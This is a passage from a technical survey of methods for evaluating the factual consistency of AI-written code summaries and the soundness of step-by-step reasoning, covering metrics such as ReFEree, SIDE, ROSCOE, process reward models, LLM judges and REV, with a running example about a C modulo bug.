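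The score is 10/12, or 0.83. The second sentence could lead a programmer to read outside an array, but it lowers the score no more than the harmless remark about photo galleries does. Counting irrelevance as an error also mixes conciseness into a score meant to measure factual consistency. For example, Bae and colleagues list as an error a true sentence explaining what the UTC time standard is, because the function's reader doesn't need it.

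### ReFEree against 13 other methods

Bae and colleagues tested the method on summaries of 1,825 Python functions and 230 Java functions, each with a human-approved label from 1 (highly inconsistent) to 5 (highly consistent). The table shows how closely scores from ReFEree and six of the 13 other methods correlate with those labels, averaged over three correlation measures. G-Eval is an LLM judge that follows written evaluation steps, and FactScore splits a summary into individual facts and checks each one.

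| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Plain LLM judge | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| G-Eval | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| FactScore | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| ReFEree without the collected definitions | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| ReFEree | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Similarity to a reference was almost useless for finding factual errors in the Python summaries. ReFEree did best, partly because it received more code. When G-Eval received the same definitions, its correlations rose to 0.42 for Python and 0.46 for Java. All the LLM-based methods in the table used GPT-4.1-mini. ReFEree cost about $0.004 per summary, roughly 20 times as much as G-Eval.

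The way the researchers built the test also favours ReFEree. Ordinary summaries contained too few errors of some kinds, so they told ChatGPT to include at least one false sentence in every summary and gave it examples of the four kinds of error that ReFEree checks for. Mistakes that models make unprompted may be harder to fit into these categories.

ChatGPT also helped produce the labels. For each one, it answered in three roles, such as code reviewer, and proposed the majority answer, which three people then kept or changed. In a check against labels that people had written from scratch, 89.5% were identical and the rest differed by at most one point. This supports the overall labels, but the labels for single sentences are weaker evidence because ChatGPT proposed them by answering nearly the same questions that ReFEree uses. ReFEree matched 93% of them, perhaps partly because two OpenAI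 models gave similar answers.

### Comparing a summary directly with the code

A method that takes less compute measures the similarity between the summary and the code itself, without a reference summary or an LLM judge. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo and Di Penta, 2023) introduced one such metric, SIDE. It uses a small language model to turn the code and the summary into embeddings, then scores their similarity from -1 to 1, with higher scores for closer embeddings.

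An ordinary language model wouldn't necessarily place a function near its description, so the researchers trained theirs on sets of three items: a function, a suitable summary and an unsuitable one. Training moves the function's embedding towards the suitable summary and away from the other. This is called contrastive learning. For each set, the quantity that training reduces has this general form:

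```text
loss = max(0, distance(code, suitable) − distance(code, unsuitable) + margin)
```

The loss reaches zero once the suitable summary is closer to the code than the unsuitable one by at least the margin.

Mastropaolo and Di Penta found that SIDE correlated better with Roy and colleagues' human ratings than any other metric they tested. Zhou and colleagues later used the adequacy ratings from the same data and found average correlations of about 0.15 for BLEU, 0.26 for SIDE and 0.35 for a plain LLM judge. But on Bae and colleagues' test, SIDE's correlation was -0.05 for Python and 0.03 for Java.

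Bae and colleagues attribute these results to SIDE's training on short summaries. The original version was also trained only on Java, which could explain the Python result but not the Java one. The choice of unsuitable summaries used as negative examples may also matter. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2026) describes a Python version trained on 251,820 matching pairs of code and summary, with unrelated summaries as the negative examples. A model trained this way can learn to reject "opens a network connection" as a summary of `prev` without learning to tell whether `prev` wraps round. The faulty C version and the correct Python version also contain the same expression, `(i - 1) % n`, so their embeddings would probably be very close. SIDE is better suited to finding comments attached to the wrong function than to finding false details.

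### Testing whether a summary is useful

People read summaries to understand code, so a tester can measure whether a summary helps them. Mastropaolo and Di Penta describe an experiment by Stapleton and colleagues in which 45 students and professional developers did significantly better on comprehension tasks with human-written summaries than with generated ones. The BLEU and ROUGE scores of the generated summaries did not correlate with how well the participants did.

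That experiment predates today's models, and the quality of developers' own summaries varies. In Crupi and colleagues' study, people's adequacy ratings averaged 2.97 for developers' Java summaries and 4.68 for GPT-4-turbo's. But a high rating doesn't prove that a summary would help someone complete a task.

Comprehension experiments are slow, so a tester could replace the reader with a model. The model answers questions about the code using only the summary, and the grader gets the right answers by running the program. One question might be what `prev(0, 5)` returns. A summary with the phrase "wrapping to the end" would lead the model to answer 4, which is right for the Python version but wrong for the C version. The summary "Takes two integers and returns an integer" doesn't give the model enough information to answer. The test can catch false statements and omissions, but only those the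 questions cover.

Another option is to have a model write a program from the summary and compare its behaviour with the original's, as in a round-trip check. This tests how much information the summary contains, not how useful it is to a reader. A line-by-line paraphrase of a long function could pass easily while saving the reader no time, and a good one-sentence summary could fail because it leaves out how the function handles a rare input.

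### Context outside the function

A grader that sees only one function may reject true statements about it. For *Context Matters*, Petrachini, de França and Araújo (2026) had three models write documentation for Python methods, showing them the method alone, its class or its whole file. One method, in a library for web requests, guesses a page's text encoding in a single line. A model that saw the whole file, including its comments, added that the library uses this guess as a fallback when no encoding is set, which is clear only from another part of the file. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also received the surrounding code and ranked this summary first. Without that code, it could not have confirmed the statement.

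More context uses more tokens and doesn't always help. In this study, the average prompt for writing a summary grew from 277 tokens for the method alone to 13,233 for the whole file with its comments. ReFEree's correlation on Python fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.45, when Bae and colleagues also included the dependencies of the collected definitions. Its checks for functionality errors were wrong 2.6% of the time for functions with no dependencies and 10.6% for those with 11 or more.

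### What claim-by-claim checks leave out

A method that checks only the claims in a summary can't penalise omissions. ReFEree should give a perfect 1.0 to "Takes two integers and returns an integer". It should also give 1.0 to "For every position after the first, returns the position before it", which is true of the C version but omits the one case where it fails. Bae and colleagues state that their method doesn't assess completeness.

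Bae and colleagues found that people gave 183 developer-written Python descriptions an average of 4.94 out of 5 for factual consistency. Crupi and colleagues found an average of 2.97 for the adequacy of developers' comments. Although the two studies used different functions and languages, together they suggest that developers' comments are usually true and often incomplete. G-Eval gave the 183 Python descriptions an average of only 3.04 for consistency. It may have marked them down for being brief, even though it was instructed to grade consistency.

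A judge grading adequacy has to decide what the summary should have contained, which is harder than checking a statement against the code. In one study covered by Farjana and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with experts 94.6% of the time on whether a summary was trivial, but only 72% on whether it was sufficient.

### Long summaries

Averaging over sentences can reward padding. If a summary of the C version consists only of the false sentence about wrapping round, it passes three of four checks and scores 0.75. Adding "The function takes two integers" and "It returns an integer" raises the score to 11/12, or 0.92, although the summary is just as misleading. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that the same error can lower the score less in a longer summary, and argue that people grade this way too. A tester who wants to keep padding from hiding errors can report the number of false statements alongside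 the average.

Petrachini and colleagues found evidence against a simple preference for longer text, another possible bias in LLM judges. Their judge ranked each developer's description against two generated ones. The developers' descriptions had a median length of 94 characters, compared with 586 for summaries that the models wrote from the method alone. The judge still ranked the developer's description first in 51% to 53% of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini and 42% to 47% with DeepSeek v3.2. It did so less than 10% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the shortest summaries of the three models.

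Developers' descriptions won more often when they were longer. Petrachini and colleagues take this as further evidence that the judge rewards information rather than length. But the same pattern could appear if the judge partly rewarded length, so the wins by short descriptions are stronger evidence.

It is also unclear how well this judge reflects human opinion. Two of the researchers ranked the summaries in a sample of 20 tasks, and the judge's alpha was 0.33 with one and 0.41 with the other. Their alpha with each other was only 0.11, so the sample is weak evidence of which rankings were right. A more direct test would be to add a true but redundant sentence to each summary and check whether the judge's score goes up.

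## Finding errors in the steps of a written rationale

A grader can check most sentences of a summary separately. The steps of a rationale build on one another, so one false step can spoil those that follow. Here is a rationale for what the C version of `prev` returns when `i` is 0 and `n` is 5:

1. `i - 1` is -1.
2. The remainder of -1 on division by 5 is 4.
3. Position 4 is the last position in a five-item list.
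4. The function therefore returns the last position.

Step 2 is false in C, where the remainder is -1. Step 3 is true. Step 4 follows from the steps before it but is false. Graders usually look for the first false step, because it is unclear how to mark later steps that reason correctly from a false premise.

### Dividing a rationale into steps

The simplest way to get separate steps is to ask the model to number them. When the reasoning already exists, most researchers split it at blank lines. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) splits only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence, because splitting at every blank line can cut a piece of code or algebra in two.

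A language model can also divide a rationale into steps, but it may change the text. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a model for this, and it altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller units, usually treating each sentence as a step but splitting a sentence that has two functions, such as giving a result and then a plan to check it.

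The number of faulty steps depends partly on this choice, so counts from rationales divided in different ways are not comparable.

### What counts as an error

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria researchers use into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. Soundness covers roughly the first two, so a sound step can be true and well supported but contribute nothing to the answer.

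Even for soundness, a grader needs rules for borderline cases. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) defines the first error as the earliest step containing a false statement about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the rationale's earlier steps. Trying an approach and abandoning it is not an error, but a false claim made during the attempt is, even if the model later corrects it or never uses it. A plausible claim without a proof is acceptable.

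Zheng and colleagues differ on the last rule. They count a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, so the same solution could pass under one set of rules and fail under the other.

People often disagree about where an error is. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators independently read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. They named the same first faulty step only 43% of the time, or 64% if adjacent steps counted as a match. A grader's choice of step may therefore be defensible even when it differs from the labeled one.

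### Early scores for whole rationales

In 2022, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 automatic scores for rationales. They first sorted reasoning errors into nine types, including arithmetic mistakes, missing steps, repetition and contradictions. Many of the scores compare embeddings, as BERTScore does. Others use an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Two of the calculations are:

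```text
alignment of a step = (1 + its highest cosine similarity
                       to any sentence in the problem) / 2

self-consistency    = 1 − the highest probability that
                       any two steps contradict each other
```

Cosine similarity ranges from -1 to 1 and is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average alignment over all the steps measures how closely the rationale keeps to the problem. Self-consistency uses the worst pair of steps, since one contradiction can undermine a whole argument.

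Neither score would reliably catch the error in the C rationale. Changing "is 4" to "is -1" would correct step 2 but would probably barely change the step's embedding. The false step also doesn't contradict the other steps, because they are all consistent with the answer being position 4.

ReCEval, a set of metrics from 2023, scores each step of a rationale for correctness and informativeness. A step is correct if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and informative if it helps reach the answer. ReCEval would therefore penalise a true but useless step, which a check for false claims would pass.

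Prompted judges soon did better. *SOCREVAL* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) asked GPT-4 to rate 756 rationales from four datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. With a plain prompt, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.40 with people's. The correlation rose to 0.58 when the prompt told GPT-4 to answer the question itself, analyse the rationale in words, and consider both the explanation and the answer before rating it. That was better than ROSCOE, even when ROSCOE had human-written rationales for comparison. But SOCREVAL gives only a single score for the whole rationale, so it doesn't locate the error. It was also tested only on rationales from GPT-3 models.

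Some newer metrics still don't check whether the steps are true. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) uses a small model to label each sentence by its role, such as claim, evidence or doubt. The score rewards sequences such as evidence followed by a claim and penalises repeated hesitation. It correlated with accuracy at 0.74 across seven models and 39 benchmarks, but part of that may come from models hesitating more on harder questions. The rationale about `prev` is sound for Python but not for C, yet it would get the same score for both.

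### Models trained on step labels

Another approach is to train a model on steps that people have marked. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues released PRM800K with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains 800,000 labels covering 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a valid step that was a poor way to proceed. The researchers used the labels only up to the first incorrect step.

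A model trained this way is called a process reward model. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score the solution. A long correct solution can therefore score lower than a short one, because each added step lowers the product. If every step has a probability of 0.98, a solution with ten steps scores 0.82 and one with thirty scores 0.55.

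Given 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics examinations, the process reward model picked one with the right answer 72.9% of the time. A model trained only on whether final answers were right did so 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time. These figures show that step labels help in choosing answers, but they don't measure how often the model found the faulty step.

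Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to measure that directly. It has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. A grader must name the first faulty step or report that there is none. Three experts had to agree on each label, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five experts did. The labels are more reliable as a result, but the most disputed cases are missing. The benchmark's score is:

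```text
F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

a = share of faulty solutions whose first error the grader locates
b = share of sound solutions the grader passes
```

A grader that passes everything has a = 0, so it scores 0. In 2024, the process reward models available to download did worse than general models that Zheng and colleagues simply prompted to criticise each step, especially on the harder problems.

Some of those process reward models had learned from automatic labels. To label a step, a program lets a model continue from it several times and counts how often the continuations reach the right answer. The count measures how promising the step is, not whether it is true, because a model can recover from a false step or fail after a true one. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) used such labels to train a model that judges the reasoning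 behind software tests. When people checked 450 step labels, they corrected 46, or about 10%.

### Current scores

A good LLM judge now does well on the easier parts of ProcessBench. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested one on 200 solutions from the benchmark's two easiest subsets. The judge correctly identified the first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and accepted 97 of 100 sound ones, for an F1 of about 0.91.

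Locating an error remains harder than recognising a sound solution. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes PRO, a method that looks for where an error began rather than where it became visible. Across four underlying models, PRO accepted 91% to 95% of the sound school-level solutions but located only 68% to 81% of the first errors.

Wang and colleagues tested judges on Hard2Verify, which has 200 human-labelled solutions to advanced competition problems. The score is again a harmonic mean, this time of the percentage of faulty steps flagged and the percentage of sound steps passed.

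| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, best of three runs | 69.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, three runs combined | 82.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 missed 37.5% of the faulty steps. The best process reward models scored only 35 to 60 on this benchmark in earlier tests.

The last row is a "jury" of three copies of the same open model. Each copy listed the defects it found, then the copies debated them under a moderator that had access to the discussion but not the solution. The jury cost $12.35 for the whole benchmark, compared with $79.13 for Opus alone.

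Most of the gain came from pooling the lists. Accepting every step that any juror had flagged did nearly as well as discussion, and better for two of the six juries. A majority vote did much worse because the jurors often flagged different steps, so many real errors got only one vote.

### Giving the judge the answer key

Most reasoning benchmarks have a key to the final answers, which a tester can show to the judge. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether the key helps a judge check the reasoning or only the conclusion. They took 79 difficult physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a numbered solution to every question, giving 237 in total.

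Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated the errors in all of them. The lead researcher then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No error | 130 |
| Right | Contains an error | 24 |
| Wrong | Contains an error | 83 |

The researchers tested the judges under six conditions. The main comparison was between judges that saw only the question and solution and judges that also saw the answer key. When the key was included, the prompt described it as known to be correct and warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The table averages the results over eight judges. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the second and third rows, so guessing would give 0.5.

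| | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Faulty solutions flagged | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Sound solutions passed | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| First error located exactly | 0.261 | 0.379 |

Almost all of the improvement in finding faulty solutions came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that the judges flagged rose by 0.299. For the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the share changed by -0.083 (95% interval -0.196 to 0.030). The key therefore didn't detectably help the judges find faulty reasoning behind right answers, though 24 solutions are too few to rule out a small effect.

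A program that only compared each final answer with the key would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this set, higher than the judges' average. It would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers and none of the 24 with hidden errors.

The judges differed widely. Without the key, Claude Fable 5 was the best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.844. It flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the faulty solutions but also 92% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.525.

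Showing the judges one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, did not help. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.614, and the judges located the first error exactly in 19.6% of faulty solutions. Each extra step gives the judge another chance to flag an error that isn't there, and the judge can't use the hidden conclusion as a clue.

### Replacing the key with a wrong answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they changed only the key. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they gave seven of the judges the solution's own wrong answer as the key and described it as known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true key and 38.9 points lower than with no key. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions without a key but only 19% with the false one.

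The false key also led judges to pass solutions whose errors they had found without a key. In 177 cases, a judge without a key correctly identified the first faulty step. When given the false key, the judge passed the same solution in 98 of those cases (55%), compared with 2 when given the true key.

Conversely, when the researchers gave the judge a wrong answer as the key for 50 sound solutions, the share it flagged rose by 0.580. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge placed the error in a middle step rather than in the conclusion, so it had reported a nonexistent error that would account for the mismatch with the key.

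A judge can reasonably use a key that it believes is correct, but a tester who supplies the key can't tell from the overall score how well the judge checks reasoning. Bad keys also occur by accident. The researchers found wrong or physically flawed answers in the keys for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, and corrected the keys of the questions they kept. A judge that writes its own answer first, as in SocREval, might be misled by its own mistake in the same way.

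A better test hides the answer key from the judge, uses it only to group solutions by whether they reached the right answer, and reports the judge's error rate for each group.

### How much the errors matter

An error in a rationale with the right answer may be trivial. For example, a rationale about `prev(3, 5)` in C might read: "A remainder in C is never negative when the divisor is positive. `2 % 5` is 2, so the function returns 2." The first sentence is false, but the right answer doesn't depend on it.

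Of the 24 hidden errors in the physics study, eight were in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer. Only two were failures in the main argument. In one, the model was asked whether a violin's resonance frequency would rise or fall when a mute was attached to the bridge. It answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude would decrease. The answer was correct, but the frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

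These two solutions make up about 1% of the 154 with right answers. The true share could be higher, because the people and models who labelled the errors knew the answers and may have missed subtle faults in solutions that reached the right one.

Solutions that reach the right answer contain faulty steps more often in harder mathematics. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps in 3.5% of such solutions to school-level problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad problems. The solutions came from 2024 models.

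Lee and colleagues traced what happens to errors in a model's reasoning by turning each piece of reasoning into a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that use it. In three reasoning models, 79.6% of the faulty steps had no path to a final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% to a right one.

Language models drew the arrows and decided which steps were faulty, so the exact shares are uncertain. The shares also come from long exploratory reasoning, which contains many more false starts than a finished solution. Still, they show that rejecting every rationale with an error would discard many that reach the right answer.

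An error count is more informative when it accounts for severity. Wang and colleagues had a jury of four open models examine 1,920 attempts by Nemotron 3 Super at problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Final answer | Defects per solution | Of which fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Wrong | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The jury reported at least one defect above its lowest severity level in 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers (97%), but also in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers (33%). Nobody checked these reports by hand, so some of the 505 may be false alarms.

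The researchers then had Nemotron retry the 877 flagged problems. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong with them and how serious the errors were. The descriptions therefore helped on average, though some may have been inaccurate.

An error that leaves the final answer correct can still matter, depending on what the rationale is for. The false sentence about remainders doesn't matter to someone who needs only the return value of `prev(3, 5)`, but a student who learns the rule from it will write the faulty translation.

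### Checking a rationale against an execution trace

Rationales about code are easier to check than ones about physics, because running the program gives the correct value at many of the steps. An execution trace records the lines that ran and the values that variables took. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) obtains traces with Snoop, a Python debugging tool that logs each executed line, function call, return and variable change.

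The body of `prev` is a single line, so a line-by-line trace would show only its arguments and result. To see the values in between, a tester can split the expression:

```c
int a = i - 1;
int r = a % n;
return r;
```

For `i = 0` and `n = 5`, the trace gives a value for each claim in the rationale from the first section.

| Claim | Python | C |
|---|---|---|
| `i - 1` is -1 | `a` is -1: true | `a` is -1: true |
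| The remainder of -1 on division by `n` is `n - 1` | `r` is 4: true | `r` is -1: false |
| The function returns the last index | returns 4: true | returns -1: false |

The trace acts as an answer key for the individual steps, and the first mismatch is the first error. But a trace, like a test, covers only one input. With `n = 1`, the C program returns 0, which equals `n - 1`, so the false claim about remainders would pass.

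A grader also has to match each sentence with a value in the trace, unless the model states its predictions in a fixed format. In *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), print statements mark selected points in the program, and the model must reason about each point and then predict the printed output. *CWM* (2025) describes a model that predicts the whole execution trace line by line. A program can then count the predicted values that exactly match the real ones, without a judge.

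Checking each step exposes errors that may not show in the final output. *ExecVerify* (2026) shows a model trained only to predict inputs and outputs describing loop steps that never ran, because it ignored a condition that two positions must differ. A model also trained on intermediate steps correctly skipped those parts of the loop.

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, used program execution to find faulty reasoning for closer study. They asked four reasoning models to predict the results of 427 Python programs on 12 inputs each. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and kind of input. For the wrong predictions, the researchers located the first statement where the reasoning departed from the program's real behaviour.

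The errors fell into nine groups, including arithmetic mistakes, skipped statements and misread inputs. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet misjudged how Python's `split()` divides text. Giving the models a tool for calculations corrected 58% of the computation errors. The study examined only wrong predictions, so it doesn't show how often correct predictions rested on faulty reasoning.

Some claims cannot be checked with a trace alone. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) translates a model's claims about code into a formal language and checks them with a deterministic tool. The tool confirmed the model's reasoning in 13 of 20 cases about variables that a program might read before giving them a value. The reasoning in the other seven was not necessarily wrong, just as a failed proof does not show that a claim is false.

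*VeryTrace* (2026) does something similar for reasoning in general. A model labels each step as an assumption, a deduction, a calculation or a conclusion, lists the earlier steps it depends on, and rewrites calculations as expressions that a computer can evaluate. This translation can introduce errors. If the checker evaluated `-1 % 5` by Python's rules, it would get 4 and approve a step giving that result in a rationale about C, where the correct result is -1.

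### Right verdicts that blame the wrong line

An explanation can also be wrong even when the verdict is right. Farrag found that, on short functions, models nearly always identified the planted bug when they correctly rejected a program. Simulation code is harder, because a program can run without errors and still produce incorrect physics.

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 32 Python programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. They made a faulty copy of each, for example by reversing a sign, so that it still ran but gave physically impossible results. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash first judged each program by reading it. The models could then take up to six actions, such as changing the simulation or analysing its output, before giving a final verdict.

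Running the code helped most when a model was weak at reading it. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning gained 9.3 percentage points in accuracy, while Gemini 3.7 Flash with extended reasoning, which was already right 93% of the time, gained only 1.9 points.

Another language model then graded the explanations each model gave when it correctly rejected a faulty program. Even with extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified none of the planted defects in 31% of its explanations and made a false claim about the code in 21%. Gemini 3.7 Flash always identified at least one real defect and made false claims in 3.2% of its explanations. The percentages are imprecise because there were only 32 original programs, and the grading model could have made mistakes.

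Gemini 2.5 Flash often detected the effect of a reversed sign in the output but attributed it to a different part of the program. An execution trace would confirm the strange values the model reported but wouldn't show which line caused them. A developer can test the diagnosis by changing only the line the model identified and rerunning the simulation.

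## Testing whether a rationale supports and explains its answer

Even when every step in a rationale is true, the rationale can fail to support its answer, tell the reader anything new, or affect the model's answer. Suppose we ask a model whether the C translation of `prev` is correct, and it answers no. Here are three rationales it might give, each produced in a different way.

| Rationale | What decided the verdict | Points to the answer | Adds relevant information | Played a part |
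|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The translation is not correct." | The verdict would be the same without this text | yes | no | no |
| "In C, the remainder of -1 on division by 5 is -1, so `prev(0, 5)` returns -1." | A note in the prompt said the code had failed review | yes | yes | no |
| "Computing a remainder usually takes longer than making a comparison." | Deleting this sentence changes the verdict to "correct" | no | no | yes |

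All three statements are true, so a grader that looks only for false steps would pass them all.

### Predicting the answer from the rationale

The most direct test of support is to hide the answer and ask a reader which answer the reasoning leads to. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) applied this test to six models answering multiple-choice questions on history, politics and general facts in six languages. They translated the reasoning into English, removed the final answer and had Llama-4-Scout pick the option that the remaining text supported.

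That option differed from the model's answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of cases in English and 8.5% to 13.3% in Korean, depending on the model. Mismatches were more common when the answer was wrong, at 3.4% to 12.9% in English. The exact rates are doubtful, because Llama-4-Scout chose the same option as human annotators in only 15 of 24 cases. Some of the Korean mismatches may also be translation errors.

Label-consistency metrics measure support by how much a rationale helps a second model, called the simulator, to predict the answer:

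```text
label consistency = accuracy given question and rationale
                  − accuracy given question alone
```

If the simulator correctly predicts 60 of 100 answers from the questions alone and 85 when it also sees the rationales, the score is 25 percentage points. Its predictions should be compared with the model's answers rather than the answer key, because a rationale can support a wrong answer well.

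These metrics can give high scores to a rationale that merely restates the answer, a problem called leakage. For example, a simulator that reads "The translation is not correct" can predict the verdict perfectly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead measures support by how much uncertainty remains in a second model's answer after it reads the reasoning, but a bare restatement would do well on this measure too.

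LAS (leakage-adjusted simulatability), a 2020 metric, reduces the effect of leakage by scoring leaking and non-leaking rationales separately and averaging the two scores. Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 don't leak and don't change it. The ordinary average is 24 points, but LAS is 15. A set of empty rationales can still get a positive LAS score.

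### REV and the value of new information

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) compare each rationale with a sentence that only combines the question and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", this baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is the extra information that the rationale gives a model trying to predict the answer:

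```text
REV = log P(answer | rationale and baseline)
    − log P(answer | baseline)
```

Two trained models supply the probabilities, one for each line. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.59 if the probability of the answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and -0.51 if it falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A rationale that repeats the baseline should score about zero.

The baseline already contains the answer, so a perfect model would gain no information from any rationale. REV works because its models are imperfect and don't always identify which words in the baseline are the answer. The score therefore measures information that a particular kind of model can use, and Chen and colleagues found that the score varied with the model.

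The REV paper compares REV with LAS and a similar metric, RQ, on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with five options each. All three metrics scored human-written rationales highest. LAS and RQ also gave high scores to the empty baseline sentences, while REV scored them low. That low score isn't independent evidence for REV, because REV's formula subtracts what the baseline provides.

Human ratings give better evidence of how well these metrics work. Crowdworkers rated rationales from four sources on 230 ECQA questions, and REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers did. LAS and RQ reversed two of the sources. On another set of 250 rationales, written by GPT-3, REV matched human judgments of whether a rationale supported its answer about 80% of the time.

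REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is true, and it can give a high score to a rationale that supports a wrong answer well. LaMDA, an older Google model, answered only 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 77% for GPT-3, but its rationales had a higher average score (0.99 versus 0.92).

### FRAME's three axioms

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested the label-consistency metrics themselves. They proposed three axioms for a good metric:

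1. The model's bare answer, used as a rationale, should get the highest score, because nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself.
2. Rewording that answer should barely change the score, but changing its meaning should change the score a lot.
3. The score for the bare answer should not depend on how well the model performs the task.

The table shows three versions of the metric on e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A good metric scores high in the first two columns and low in the last.

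| Simulator | Score for the bare answer | Change when the meaning changes | Gap between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on correct answers | -1.7 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| Pretrained, then trained on the model's answers | 9.1 | 5.2 | 33.0 |
| Trained only on the model's answers | 54.8 | 40.8 | 1.9 |

Chan and colleagues blame pretraining, the general training on large amounts of text that most language models receive. A pretrained simulator can often predict the answer without a rationale. If it is right 90% of the time from the question alone, even showing it the answer can raise its accuracy by only 10 percentage points. The room for improvement also depends on whether the model being explained gave the answer that the simulator expected.

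Their own metric, in the last row, leaves out pretraining. On two sets of commonsense questions, it also did best on the first and third axioms but was much less sensitive to changes in meaning than the metric in the first row (about 26 points against 84). No version was best on all three axioms across the datasets.

People acting as simulators can't forget what they know, so Chan and colleagues shifted every letter in the text by one place, turning "hello" into "ifmmp". Five people then had to learn patterns from encrypted examples. The gain from seeing the bare answer rose from 52 points with ordinary text to 72 with encrypted text.

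FRAME gives the highest score to a rationale that only states the answer, while REV treats that rationale as worthless. Both choices make sense, since FRAME tests whether a rationale is consistent with its answer and REV tests how much information it adds. But FRAME's remedy of using a simulator without pretraining is hard to apply to rationales about code, because such a simulator is unlikely to be able to interpret an explanation of, for example, how C handles remainders.

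### Whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning

A rationale may also help a reader work out the rest of a solution. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this by taking stronger models' reasoning that had reached the right answer, cutting it off at many points, and letting a weaker model continue from each. The score, called transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy over the cut points. If the weaker model fails after 20% and 40% of the reasoning but succeeds after 60%, 80% and 100%, the score is 0.6.

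The researchers compared 12 open reasoning models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions, with Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B as the weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked 11th for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for transfer utility, with an accuracy of 70%. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was -0.39, so the reasoning of more accurate models tended to be harder to continue from, with clear exceptions. Longer reasoning tended to score higher.

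Leakage affects this test too, because the weaker model can copy an answer already stated. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded beginnings that stated the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science. The old and new rankings were otherwise fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.81.

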